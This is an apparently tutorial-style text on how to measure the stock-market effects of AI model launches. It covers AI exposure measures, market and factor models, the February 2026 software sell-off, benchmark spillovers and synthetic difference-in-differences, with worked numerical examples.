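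Exposure also had a 75% larger effect on share returns during the event window when it came entirely from core tasks. This suggests that investors expected companies to save on labour, though few can have studied occupations in such detail within two weeks.

Gross profitability also increased after the release, by 0.13 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of exposure. This measure is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold, divided by its total assets. Revenue did not change significantly, so the extra profit seems to have come from lower costs.

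Analysts also became more optimistic about exposed companies. Between December 2022 and May 2023, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a $0.11, or 2.6%, increase in forecast earnings per share for 2023. Forecasts of long-term growth also rose, but the increases in forecast earnings for 2024 and 2025 were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Eisfeldt and colleagues entered the revised forecasts into a discounted cash flow model, with a discount rate of 12.3% and growth that gradually slows to 2% a year. This produced a 6.7% increase in company value, compared with a 1.7% move in share prices.

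On those figures, investors did not overreact, but the calculation depends heavily on analysts' forecasts. Few large companies can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT quickly enough to add 2.6% to their 2023 earnings. Analysts may have raised their forecasts for unrelated reasons that also favoured companies with many office workers, or because share prices had already risen. The profit figures are better evidence because companies actually earned the money, although other economic changes could have helped the same companies.

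More recent evidence confirms that the measure predicts which companies use AI. According to a conference transcript in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert said in May 2026 that companies with higher exposure were much more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job advertisements by the end of 2024. This was especially true of exposed companies that already employed many people with technical skills, which fits the finding about data assets. Schubert also cautioned that most labour market studies had so far found fairly small effects on employment. One possible reason is that total employment figures combine jobs that gain from AI with jobs that lose.

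Schubert offers the occupation and company scores for download, so other researchers can settle their ranking before the next launch. They would need to update it first, because scores for a 2023 chatbot are a poor guide to which companies will be most affected by agents that can do a day's programming on their own.

### Labels and the words companies use

Some researchers classify companies by the labels that the companies or others give them. Labels are quick to obtain, and for crypto tokens, which have no staff or annual reports, a listing site's category is often the only information available. But a label is little guide to profits. During the internet boom, a dotcom name raised a company's share price whether or not the company did much business online.

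The words used in earnings calls, where managers discuss results with analysts, provide somewhat more information. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) used them to study companies that might adopt DeepSeek's R1 model. It counted a company as highly exposed if managers or analysts had used any generative AI terms in its calls during 2023 and 2024. At least half of the companies had no such terms in their calls. Zhao excluded AI providers and their hardware suppliers from this sample because a cheap open model should hurt them and help their customers.

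From 21 to 28 January 2025, the highly exposed companies gained 1.2% more than the others, after adjustment for the market and two other factors. Zhao estimates that this difference was worth $200.4 billion across 733 companies, about a third of what Nvidia alone lost on 27 January. The AI providers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. An index that held both groups would have shown only their combined result.

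The gain was larger for companies that had trouble raising money and for those with more reason to protect trade secrets, such as those that spend heavily on research. Both findings make sense if investors expected companies to use R1. DeepSeek let anyone download the model for free, and a company that runs it on its own computers does not have to send confidential data to an outside provider. In later earnings calls, the exposed companies were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or other open models.

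Donald Trump was inaugurated on the day of R1's release, and investors were worried about tariffs that week. Zhao therefore ranked companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs, and found no similar gap. Companies that had talked about other kinds of AI but not generative AI didn't gain either.

The choice of window is less convincing. Zhao ended it on 28 January because US searches for DeepSeek peaked that day. The crash in chip shares the day before had probably prompted many of those searches, so the end date depends partly on prices. The result also held in a longer window, but investors who sold chip shares on 27 January may have moved the money into other companies connected to AI, whether or not R1 would help those companies. Zhao's draft is marked preliminary.

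### Past co-movement with AI use

A researcher can also measure exposure from share prices, by looking for companies whose shares have tended to rise when people use more AI. Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski did this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* with data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than most AI users.

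For each week, the researchers calculated the growth in tokens, spending and active users. They used growth because share prices should respond to unexpected changes in AI use, and investors already knew that total use was rising. They combined the three growth series into one index, the AI factor, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how several series move together. The AI factor accounts for 56.5% of the variation in the three series.

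They then estimated this equation for each company over the previous 13 weeks:

r = α + β_AI × AI + β_m × r_m + ε

Here r is the company's weekly return and r_m is the return of the whole market, both minus the interest rate on safe assets. AI is the AI factor, α is a constant, and ε is the part of the company's return that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β_AI, or AI beta, measures the company's exposure to AI. In weeks when AI use grew quickly, a company with a positive AI beta tended to have a higher return than its usual relationship with the market would imply.

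Thirteen weeks of data are too few to estimate three coefficients precisely, so many individual AI betas must be badly wrong. Averaging over the about 680 companies in each fifth reduces the problem. Random errors in sorting companies into fifths should usually shrink the gap between the top and bottom fifths.

The report by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski covers 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the release to five trading days later, companies with high AI betas gained 1.7% more than those with low ones. Adjusting for the five common factors and for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, reduced the gap to 0.9%, so nearly half of the original gap came from characteristics that the exposed companies shared with many others. The remaining 0.9% is also less certain, since chance alone could produce a gap that large up to one time in ten.

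The gap began to open before the releases. It reaches about 3.5% when measured from five trading days before a release to ten days after. Leaks could explain the early part, but so could a trend unrelated to the launches.

Companies with high AI betas also did better in weeks without a release from a leading developer. A portfolio that bought the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas and shorted the fifth with the lowest, rebalancing weekly, earned 60.4 basis points a week from March 2024 to March 2026. In the weeks without a release, it earned 34.3 basis points a week. An event study that attributes the whole gap in returns around a launch to the launch will therefore overstate the launch's effect.

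At 60.4 basis points a week, the portfolio would earn about 31% a year before compounding. Some of that may be a reward for risk, if investors demand a higher return on shares that would suffer from a slowdown in AI. But 31% would be extremely high for a permanent reward. It seems more likely that AI repeatedly advanced faster than investors expected during these two years, which the researchers also consider possible. General excitement about AI is a weaker explanation, because the weekly gap was still 69.1 basis points when they controlled for Google searches about AI in estimating AI betas, and 53.1 when they controlled for the returns of AI-themed funds.

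AI betas and task scores pick out very different companies. In the S&P 500, the advertising software company AppLovin has the highest average AI beta and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. AMD sells chips for AI and is among the 15 large companies with the highest task exposure, yet its AI beta is among the 15 most negative. When Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski converted their measure into scores for occupations, those scores had almost no correlation with Eisfeldt and colleagues' task scores or with three other established measures.

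A researcher should therefore choose the measure that fits the effect being studied. Task scores suit a launch that could lower the cost of office work. For Kimi K3, which added a strong competitor without lowering prices much, the share of revenue that each company earns from selling models would be more useful. A researcher who reports several measures should choose the main one before calculating returns, since different measures can easily lead to different results.

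### Labs without a share price

A model release most directly affects its developer and the developer's closest competitors. But the leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares for most of the period since ChatGPT's release. Investors valued them only in funding rounds and private sales, which were usually too far apart to show the effect of one launch.

Researchers can use the shares of listed part-owners as proxies for AI labs, such as Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon or Alphabet for Anthropic, but these proxies are weak. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion owns 10% of a lab worth $500 billion. Its stake is worth $50 billion, or 2.5% of its own value. If a successful launch makes the lab 20% more valuable, the owner's shares should rise by only 0.5%, well within an ordinary day's movement. The launch may also affect the owner's other businesses. Alphabet develops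 competing models, so a strong release from Anthropic could raise the value of Alphabet's stake but lower the value of its own AI products.

Pre-IPO futures are more direct. These contracts pay out according to a private company's share price when trading begins, or some other estimate of the company's value. Their prices can respond within minutes, including at night and at weekends, which helps date a reaction. But trading is often thin, so a single large order may move the price. Few people can get hold of the actual shares, so it is also hard to correct a wrong price by trading them. And if the contract pays out only when the company lists, its price depends partly on the chance and timing of a listing. A launch that persuaded the company to list sooner could raise the contract's price without raising the company's value.

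Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives researchers a daily share price, so they can now measure how the company's value changes when it releases a model, when a competitor does, or when a government proposes new rules. They could already do this for two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose steep falls after Kimi K3 show how much more strongly such companies can react than their larger rivals. Anthropic's quarterly reports should also lead analysts to publish forecasts, which would help show how much of a launch's commercial success was unexpected.

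Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in the month of its listing, so there is no share price reaction to measure for that launch. The next few launches will be hard to study because the shares will have little price history. An estimation window of 120 trading days, for example, would not be complete until May 2027. The first weeks of trading are also a poor guide to normal returns, because investors are still settling on a value and existing shareholders often cannot sell yet. Until the window is complete, a researcher could compare Anthropic's return directly with that of a group of similar companies chosen in advance, though the estimate would be less precise.

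## Estimating the return without the launch from a market model

With enough price history, a researcher can estimate a share's expected return from its own past behaviour instead of from a group of similar companies. The usual method is the market model, which splits a share's daily return into a part that follows the whole market and a part that does not:

R_i = α + β × R_m + ε

Here R_i is the return of share i, and R_m is the return of the market, usually measured by a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) is the share's usual response to a 1% move in the market, α (alpha) is its average return on days when the market is flat, and ε is the residual, the part of the return that the model doesn't explain.

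Researchers estimate α and β by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals over the estimation window. The window should be long enough to average out daily noise and recent enough to describe the company as it is at the time of the launch. It should also end before investors could have heard about the launch. In one of their studies, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu use the period from 256 to 31 trading days before the event, which leaves out the last 30 trading days in case the news leaked early.

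The abnormal return (AR) for each day of the event window, and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over n days, are then:

AR = R_i − (α + β × R_m)

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + AR_n

Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of a launch, the market falls 1% and the share falls 9%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −7.8%. If the residuals in the estimation window had a standard deviation of 2%, the t-statistic is −7.8/2 = −3.9. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 as unlikely to be chance. The exact formula also allows for errors in the estimates of α and β, but with 120 days of data this changes the result very little.

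If the abnormal returns on the next two days are −1.5% and +0.9%, the CAR is −8.4%. The standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, so the t-statistic shrinks to −2.4 even though the measured effect is larger.

The market-adjusted return is a cruder measure that requires no estimation. It is the share's return minus the market's, or −8% in this example, which is close to the market model's result because the market moved little. If the market had fallen 6%, the two methods would have differed by 1.2 percentage points.

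### What extra factors add

Shares also move together for reasons that a market index does not capture. Small companies' shares sometimes outperform large companies' shares for months, and shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets sometimes outperform expensive ones. A factor model adds these patterns to the equation. The three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French uses the market's return, the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and the return of cheap shares minus that of expensive ones. Each share has its own coefficient for each factor.

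Suppose expensive shares return 2 percentage points less than cheap ones on the day of a launch, and a software company's past returns suggest that its return usually drops by half of any such gap. The model then lowers the company's expected return by 1 percentage point. Without the extra factor, the researcher would count that point as an effect of the launch.

Adding factors to the market model can matter much more around launches than on average. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* compares the returns of shares with high and low AI betas. Adjusting for five factors and momentum removed nearly half of the return gap around releases from leading developers, but only about an eighth of the average weekly gap. A factor's good and bad weeks largely cancel out over two years, but they may not over 29 short windows.

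### The software sell-off of February 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an assistant that carries out multi-step office tasks using a customer's own files, on 12 January 2026. On Friday 30 January it added 11 plugins that adapt Cowork to particular jobs, such as sales, finance and marketing. One plugin reviews contracts and prepares legal briefings. Anthropic had presented the plugins as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

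The big losses came on Tuesday 3 February, two trading days after the release. In *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*, Easton, Ren and Reinicke put them at $285 billion across software, financial services and asset management. Selling began before the US market opened, and traders attributed it to the plugins on Anthropic's website. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by a record 16%, and London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell by nearly 13%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026).

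Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.84% that day, while the business software company ServiceNow fell 6.97%. With an assumed β of 1.2 and an α of zero, ServiceNow's expected return was −1.0% and its abnormal return was −6.0%.

Two Reuters reports gave much larger figures. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported $830 billion in losses for the S&P 500 software and services index by 4 February, and Singh and Ahmed reported about $1 trillion by 5 February. Both totals start on 28 January, two days before the plugins came out. The index was down 8.7% on 29 January, according to Chauhan (2026) in *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over*, and that day's drop accounts for well over half of the $830 billion.

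The same problem affects the percentages. Reuters reported that the index had lost nearly 13% over the five trading days from 28 January to 3 February. Most of that came from falls of 8.7% on 29 January and nearly 4% on 3 February, which leaves a loss of about 1% at most over the other three days. Two of those three were the day of the release and the Monday after it, so investors seem to have largely ignored the plugins until Tuesday.

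A researcher who dates the event by the news instead of by price moves would open the window on 30 January. A window of five trading days would then end on 5 February, when the index fell another 4.6%. That day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan linked a 10% drop in the financial data company FactSet to Opus 4.6. Bitcoin also fell 13%, and Singh and Ahmed reported that investors who had borrowed to trade were having to sell many kinds of assets. A window that closes on 3 or 4 February excludes these events, but it also excludes any slower response to the plugins.

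### January's losses in the baseline

Software shares had been falling for weeks. The largest exchange-traded fund for the sector, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. By 29 January it was about 22% below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. An estimation window that includes January distorts the results in three ways.

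1. **It lowers α.** If the wider market is flat, a 15% fall in one month of a 120-day window lowers the estimated α by about 0.13 percentage points a day. The model then treats some further decline as normal. Over a 30-day event window this would hide about 4 points of any loss.
2. **It raises the residual standard deviation.** Suppose the software index normally has a residual standard deviation of 1.5%. Adding one residual of −8.7% raises it to about 1.7% in a 120-day window and 2.4% in a 20-day window. The same abnormal return then gives a smaller t-statistic.
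3. **It includes earlier Anthropic launches.** The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* linked part of January's fall to the release of Cowork itself. Anthropic says it launched more than 30 products and features that month, according to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*. If investors were already reacting to Anthropic in January, those days do not show how software shares behave without its launches.

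Ending the estimation window on 9 January, the last trading day before Cowork, solves these problems but can bias the estimate in another way. If software shares were sliding for reasons unrelated to the plugins, the effect estimated from a model of calmer months will include the rest of that slide. Reporting results for windows that end on 9 January and on 29 January would show how much the end date changes the estimate. The choice of α makes little difference over a single day, since even January's average loss was under 1% a day.

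### A study of 135 software companies

Sharma (2026), in *The Gross Margin Paradox*, studied how the plugins affected 135 companies in 18 countries that sell software as a service, meaning online and usually by subscription. Sharma combined an event study with regressions that test which characteristics, measured before the release, predicted the largest losses. The mean buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) was −21.31%. For a period of n days, the BHAR of a company is:

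BHAR = (1 + R₁)(1 + R₂)…(1 + R_n) − (1 + B₁)(1 + B₂)…(1 + B_n)

Here R₁ to R_n are the company's daily returns and B₁ to B_n are those of the benchmark.

The losses came in three phases, and a different company characteristic predicted them in each. Market beta predicted losses on the day of the shock. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product, predicted them over five days. Sharma argues that a high gross margin, which investors usually see as a sign of protection from competitors, may instead mean that a company's value rests on software that AI can copy. Debt, which Sharma interprets as a measure of how well a company can adapt, predicted losses over thirty days.

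All three results have simpler explanations. A market model should already have removed the effect of beta. If the study only subtracted the market's return, a share with a beta of 1.8 would show an abnormal return of about −0.7% on a day when the market fell 0.84%, even if investors didn't react to the plugins. Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If a business worth $100 million loses $10 million in value, its shareholders lose 20% if it owes $50 million, but 10% if it has no debt. The gross margin result is the most interesting because arithmetic alone doesn't explain it. But companies with high gross margins may also have had more expensive shares, and investors were moving out of technology and into cheaper sectors at the time.

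The abstract gives the −21.31% without naming the benchmark or the period, and both are needed to interpret it. Struta (2026) reported that by 6 February the S&P North American Technology Software Index had lost more than 20% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 was flat. A broad benchmark would therefore remove almost none of the sector's fall. A software benchmark would remove most of it, so the figure would mean that the companies did 21% worse than their own industry, which is hard to believe of such a large sample.

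The figure of −21.31% is plausible as a BHAR against a broad index. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reported that the software index lost 25% from 12 January to 23 February. Unless the index rose between 12 and 28 January, it lost at most about 18% after 29 January, but smaller companies may well have lost more. However, a BHAR against a broad index also includes the effects of Opus 4.6, weak company results and the move out of technology. It even includes the effect of good news from Anthropic, which on 24 February announced plugins developed with software and data providers, and the software index rose 1.4%, according to Reuters (2026). The figure is therefore better evidence of how badly these companies did than of how much the earlier plugins reduced their value.

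Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu describe a further weakness of BHARs. A share that rises 10% and then falls 10% ends up 1% lower, although its average return is zero. Single shares fluctuate more than an index, so compounding reduces their returns more, and they can seem to do badly even when nothing has happened to them. With daily standard deviations of 4% for the share and 1% for the index, the typical gap is about 2 percentage points over 30 trading days and 19 points over a year. This effect cannot explain much of Sharma's figure, but it could easily mislead someone who followed the same companies until the next January.

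### When the benchmark reacts to the launch

Researchers often add an industry index to the market model to remove news that affects the whole sector. This works only if the launch leaves the index alone. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, show how it can go wrong in either direction:

- **Rivals that gain make the effect look too large.** In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD jumped 17%. If AMD made up a tenth of the benchmark, it would have raised the index by 1.7%. A model with a beta of 1 would then have expected Intel to rise by that much, and would have exaggerated its abnormal loss by 1.7 percentage points.
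- **Companies that move the same way make it look too small.** In June 2021 US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar one, rose too. An index containing Eli Lilly would have absorbed part of Biogen's gain.

The software sell-off is a case of the second kind. If a launch changes the value of every affected company by the same percentage, τ, and those companies make up a share w of the index, the index itself moves by w × τ. The measured effect is then:

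measured effect = (1 − β × w) × τ

With a β of 1 and affected companies making up 60% of the index, a true fall of 8% would appear as 3.2%.

The returns on 3 February show how much the choice of index matters. In the table, α is zero throughout, β is 1.2 for the S&P 500 and 1 for the software index, and the software index is assumed to have fallen 4%.

| | Actual return | Abnormal return against the S&P 500 | Abnormal return against the software index |
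|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | −7.0% | −6.0% | −3.0% |
| Salesforce | −6.9% | −5.8% | −2.9% |
| Microsoft | −2.9% | −1.9% | +1.1% |

Using the software index as the benchmark halves the estimated effect on ServiceNow and makes Microsoft appear to have gained. The S&P 500 contains the same companies, so it has a milder version of this problem. If software made up a tenth of the index, the rest fell only about 0.5%, and excluding software changes ServiceNow's abnormal return only slightly, to −6.4%. The greater risk with a broad index is that the abnormal return still includes the effects of other news about software. Only 71% of the S&P 500 software companies that had reported results by then had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% of technology companies overall, according to Easton and colleagues.

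Companies chosen as controls can also react to the event. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* compared eight technology vendors and sixteen financial companies with seven control firms from software and infrastructure. Around 24 February, the day of Anthropic's partnership announcement, trading volume rose to roughly twice its normal level for both the vendors and the controls, but by less than 50% for the financial companies. This suggests that investors were reassessing the controls too, though high volume doesn't prove that prices moved.

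Johannesson and colleagues suggest checking the result by dropping the affected companies from the index, using only the broad market, or looking at prices minute by minute. Another option is to estimate how the software index normally follows the market, then use the index's predicted return instead of its actual return on the day. This keeps the launch's effect on the index out of the benchmark, but the estimated launch effect then includes any other software news from that day.

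### When the factor model is wrong

Even with a clean benchmark, the estimate is wrong if the model uses the wrong beta for how much the shares move with the market. The error is the difference between the true beta and the beta used, multiplied by the market's return. If the model uses a beta of 1 for shares whose true beta is 1.5, the error is 0.025 percentage points on a day when the market rises 0.05%, about its daily average. On a day when the market rises 6%, the error is 3 points. Leaving a factor out of the model causes the same kind of error.

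Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu showed this with simulated shares that followed two factors, the market and company size. They gave the treated shares a true gain of 3% on the event day and estimated it with a model that included only the market. When the event day was random, the average error was below 0.1 percentage points. When events tended to fall on days when small companies did unusually well, the model overstated the gain by 2.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it.

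On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that financial companies with connections to Geithner gained more than others. But the connected companies also had an average beta of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for the other financial companies, and the market was moving sharply. It rose 6.5% on the next trading day and fell 8.4% a week later. On the day of the 6.5% rise, the difference in beta alone would have put the connected companies 3.9 percentage points ahead.

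Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu repeated the study over the same 11 trading days with several methods. These are the estimated effects for companies whose connection came from meetings in Geithner's schedule:

| Method | Other financial companies as controls | All listed US companies as controls |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average returns | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Market model | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Three-factor model | 1.4% | 1.4% |
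| Synthetic control | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The last method builds a weighted mix of control shares that tracked the connected companies before the event. The market and three-factor models give the same results in both columns because they do not use the control companies. With all listed companies available as controls, the mix had an average beta of 1.38, close to the connected companies' 1.43, and the estimated effect of 0.4% was too small to distinguish from zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that the original effect may have come from a poor model. Their case is strong but incomplete, because the effect remained significant when they used only financial companies as controls. Those companies matched the betas slightly less well, but they may have been a better guide to news about banking.

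### How errors grow in long windows

A small daily error can add up to a large one if it is consistently in the same direction. Before companies were announced as additions to the S&P 500, their shares gained 0.13% a day on average, compared with 0.03% for the index, a difference of 10 percentage points over 100 trading days. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that a synthetic control made of other companies rose almost as quickly. The index tends to admit companies that have been growing fast, and other companies of that kind were rising too, so the difference is little evidence that investors guessed which companies would join and bought them early.

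The market model also removed most of the rise, but only when it included α. Including α isn't always right, though, because past gains may not continue. Companies that went on to announce a merger had gained about 0.14% a day in the year before, but within about 30 days of the announcement their returns had dropped back to the market's. In the market model, α accounted for 0.08 percentage points of the earlier daily gain. Carrying that α forward for another 250 trading days would produce an abnormal loss of 20% for companies that had kept pace with the market. Software companies after January 2026 pose the opposite problem, since a negative α can make an ordinary month look like a recovery.

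An effect that keeps growing as the window gets longer is weak evidence of a slow response to news. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He, 2026) compared Taiwanese shares known for their links to AI with shares of similar companies. The AI shares did better after OpenAI's announcements, and the gap widened in longer windows. Investors may have taken time to work out what the announcements meant, but the gap would also have widened after any other date if the AI shares were already rising faster than the matched ones.

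For long periods, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend a comparison with companies that narrowly missed the same event. In hard-fought takeovers, for example, the losing bidders' returns show how the winners might have performed without the deal. Over three years, most of the statistical models, and the market model in particular, produced estimates far from that benchmark. AI launches rarely offer a similar comparison group.

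### Why short windows and many dates help

The choice of model hardly matters when returns are measured over a day or two and the events fall on many unrelated dates, because the market's good and bad days cancel out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu tested this on the day companies learned they would join the S&P 500. Five methods put the average gain between 3.05% and 3.27% for the 1980s, and between 0.85% and 1.14% for the 2010s. Across 14,847 merger announcements on 6,625 dates, subtracting the market's return gave an average three-day gain of 0.8% for the buyer, and a much more elaborate method gave 0.7%.

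AI launches only partly meet these conditions. Developers are unlikely to know what the market will do on the day of a release, but they sometimes release models in response to one another, and there are far fewer launches than mergers. If a market model leaves out a factor that typically moves 1.5% a day, and the exposed companies have an extra sensitivity of 0.5 to it, the typical error is 0.75 percentage points for one launch and about 0.14 points for the average of 30 launches on unrelated dates. An effect of 1% would be convincing as an average over those 30 launches, but not for a single launch.

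The launch of the Cowork plugins was a single event in an unsettled market. An error in beta matters little for 3 February because the market hardly moved that day. An error of 0.5 would change ServiceNow's abnormal return by only 0.4 percentage points. Leaving a software factor out of the model matters far more. The software index had fallen 8.7% three trading days earlier, before the plugins existed, so a further fall of 4% is not remarkable in itself.

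The differences between companies are better evidence. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each lost more than 15% on 3 February, and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell by a double-digit percentage (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). All three sell legal information or services, and one of the plugins did legal work. General pessimism about software would not explain why they fell more than twice as far as ServiceNow and Salesforce. The plugins probably caused much of the fall in legal publishers' shares that day, but their effect on the rest of the sector is much less certain.

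## Building a synthetic comparison group: AI tokens after ChatGPT

The market model requires a benchmark of how an asset normally behaves, and AI tokens lack a good one. A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. An AI token is one that its promoters or a listing site classifies as AI-related. Examples include the token of SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services, and Numeraire, the token of a hedge fund that invests using AI predictions.

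A researcher can build a benchmark from other tokens instead of picking one in advance, giving most weight to tokens that behaved like AI tokens before the launch. Saggu and Ante did this for ChatGPT using synthetic difference-in-differences (SDID), which combines two older methods, difference-in-differences and synthetic control. They reported that AI tokens gained more than a third within two months.

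### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (controls after − controls before)

The treated assets are those the launch should affect, and the controls are those it should not. Suppose the average cumulative return rose from 5% before a launch to 25% after it for AI tokens, and from 10% to 18% for control tokens. The estimated effect is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. The controls' initial 5-point lead doesn't affect this estimate, because the method subtracts any constant gap between the groups.

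The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before the launch. Passing this check supports the assumption, but only weakly when prices are very noisy, because noise can hide large differences in trend.

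With many assets and days, researchers usually get the same estimate from a regression:

Y_it = μ + α_i + β_t + τ × W_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome of asset i on day t, μ is a constant, α_i is a fixed difference between assets, and β_t is whatever moved all assets on day t. W_it equals 1 for treated assets after the launch and 0 otherwise. The coefficient τ is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), the mean effect of the launch on the treated assets.

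### Synthetic control

The standard example of parallel trends failing is a California law that raised cigarette taxes starting in 1989. A plain difference-in-differences comparison with 38 other states suggests the law cut sales by about 27 packs per person a year. But sales in California had already been falling faster than elsewhere, so this is probably an overestimate.

Synthetic control replaces the simple average of the 38 states with a weighted one. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, and the researcher chooses them so that the weighted average follows California as closely as possible before 1989. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect, here about 20 packs.

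For financial assets, the weighted average is a portfolio an investor could have bought. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu argue that if this portfolio tracked the treated assets before the event, its later return shows what those assets would have earned without the event. The researcher doesn't need to know which factors drive returns, but the treated assets' sensitivity to those factors has to stay the same.

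Synthetic control has to match the level of the outcome as well as its movements. If the treated asset lies above every control, no weighted average of the controls can match it, and the estimated effect includes the gap that existed before the launch.

### How SDID works

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*, combined the two methods. SDID weights the controls, as synthetic control does, but only needs them to move in parallel with the treated assets. It also weights the days before the launch. Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Difference In Differences Estimation*, explain the calculation and provide software for it. It has four steps:

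1. **Set the penalty.** The penalty stops the method from relying on very few controls. Its size is ζ = (N_tr × T_post)^¼ × σ, where N_tr is the number of treated assets, T_post is the number of days after the launch, and σ is the standard deviation of the controls' daily changes before it.
2. **Choose the unit weights.** These are the weights ω_i on the controls. They cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and together with a constant ω₀ they minimize

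   Σ_t (ω₀ + Σ_i ω_i × Y_it − Y_treated,t)² + ζ² × T_pre × Σ_i ω_i²

   Here t runs over the T_pre days before the launch, and Y_treated,t is the treated assets' average outcome on day t. The constant allows the weighted controls to run above or below the treated assets at a fixed distance. The last term is the penalty. The sum of the squared weights is 1 if a single control has all the weight and 0.1 if ten controls share it equally.
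3. **Choose the time weights.** These are the weights λ_t on the days before the launch, which also cannot be negative and add up to 1. With a constant λ₀, they minimize

   Σ_i (λ₀ + Σ_t λ_t × Y_it − Y_i,after)²

   Here Y_i,after is the average outcome of control i after the launch. Days that predict the controls' later outcomes well get the most weight. The software adds a tiny penalty so that there is only one solution.
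4. **Run the weighted regression.** This is the difference-in-differences regression with each squared error multiplied by ω_i × λ_t. It gives the same result as

   effect = D_treated − Σ_i ω_i × D_i

   where D is an asset's average outcome after the launch minus its weighted average before it.

For California, SDID gives a reduction of 15.6 packs. An earlier draft, *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018), used a smaller penalty and reported 13.4, so technical choices can change the estimate.

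### A small worked example

Suppose that one AI token and two control tokens have the following cumulative returns, in percent. The launch comes just after week 2.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI token | 30 | 35 | 55 |
| Control A | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Control B | 10 | 6 | −2 |

Before the launch, the AI token gained 5 points a week, while A gained 8 and B lost 4. Both controls continued at those rates afterwards. If the AI token had done the same, it would have reached 45 in week 4, so the true effect is 10 points.

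Plain difference-in-differences compares week 4 with the average of weeks 1 and 2. The AI token rose by 55 − 32.5 = 22.5 points and the average control by 16 − 11 = 5, so the estimated effect is 17.5 points. This is too high because the AI token was already rising faster than the average control.

Synthetic control puts all its weight on A, the control closest to the AI token's level. The estimate is 55 − 34 = 21 points, but the AI token was already 17 points ahead of A in week 2.

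SDID without the penalty weights A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, because 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5, the AI token's weekly gain. All the time weight goes to week 2, which predicts the controls' later returns better than week 1. From week 2 to week 4, the AI token gained 20 points and the weighted controls gained 0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 8 = 10. The estimated effect is the difference, 10 points, which is correct.

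The penalty pulls the weights towards equality. In this example σ and ζ are both 6, so the penalty lowers A's weight to 0.58 and raises the estimate to 14. That is a large drawback with two controls and no noise. With dozens of noisy controls, spreading the weight usually helps, because it keeps the weight from concentrating on a token that matched the treated ones by luck.

### Standard errors

Clarke and colleagues describe three ways to calculate the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error:

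- **The bootstrap** draws a new sample of assets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and runs the whole calculation again. The standard deviation over many such samples is the standard error. It is unreliable with few treated assets.
- **The jackknife** leaves out one asset at a time and keeps the original weights. It is much faster and tends to overstate the error, but it cannot handle a single treated asset.
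- **The placebo method** drops the treated assets, pretends that some randomly chosen controls were treated, and measures how widely the resulting false effects vary. It works with one treated asset but needs more controls than treated assets.

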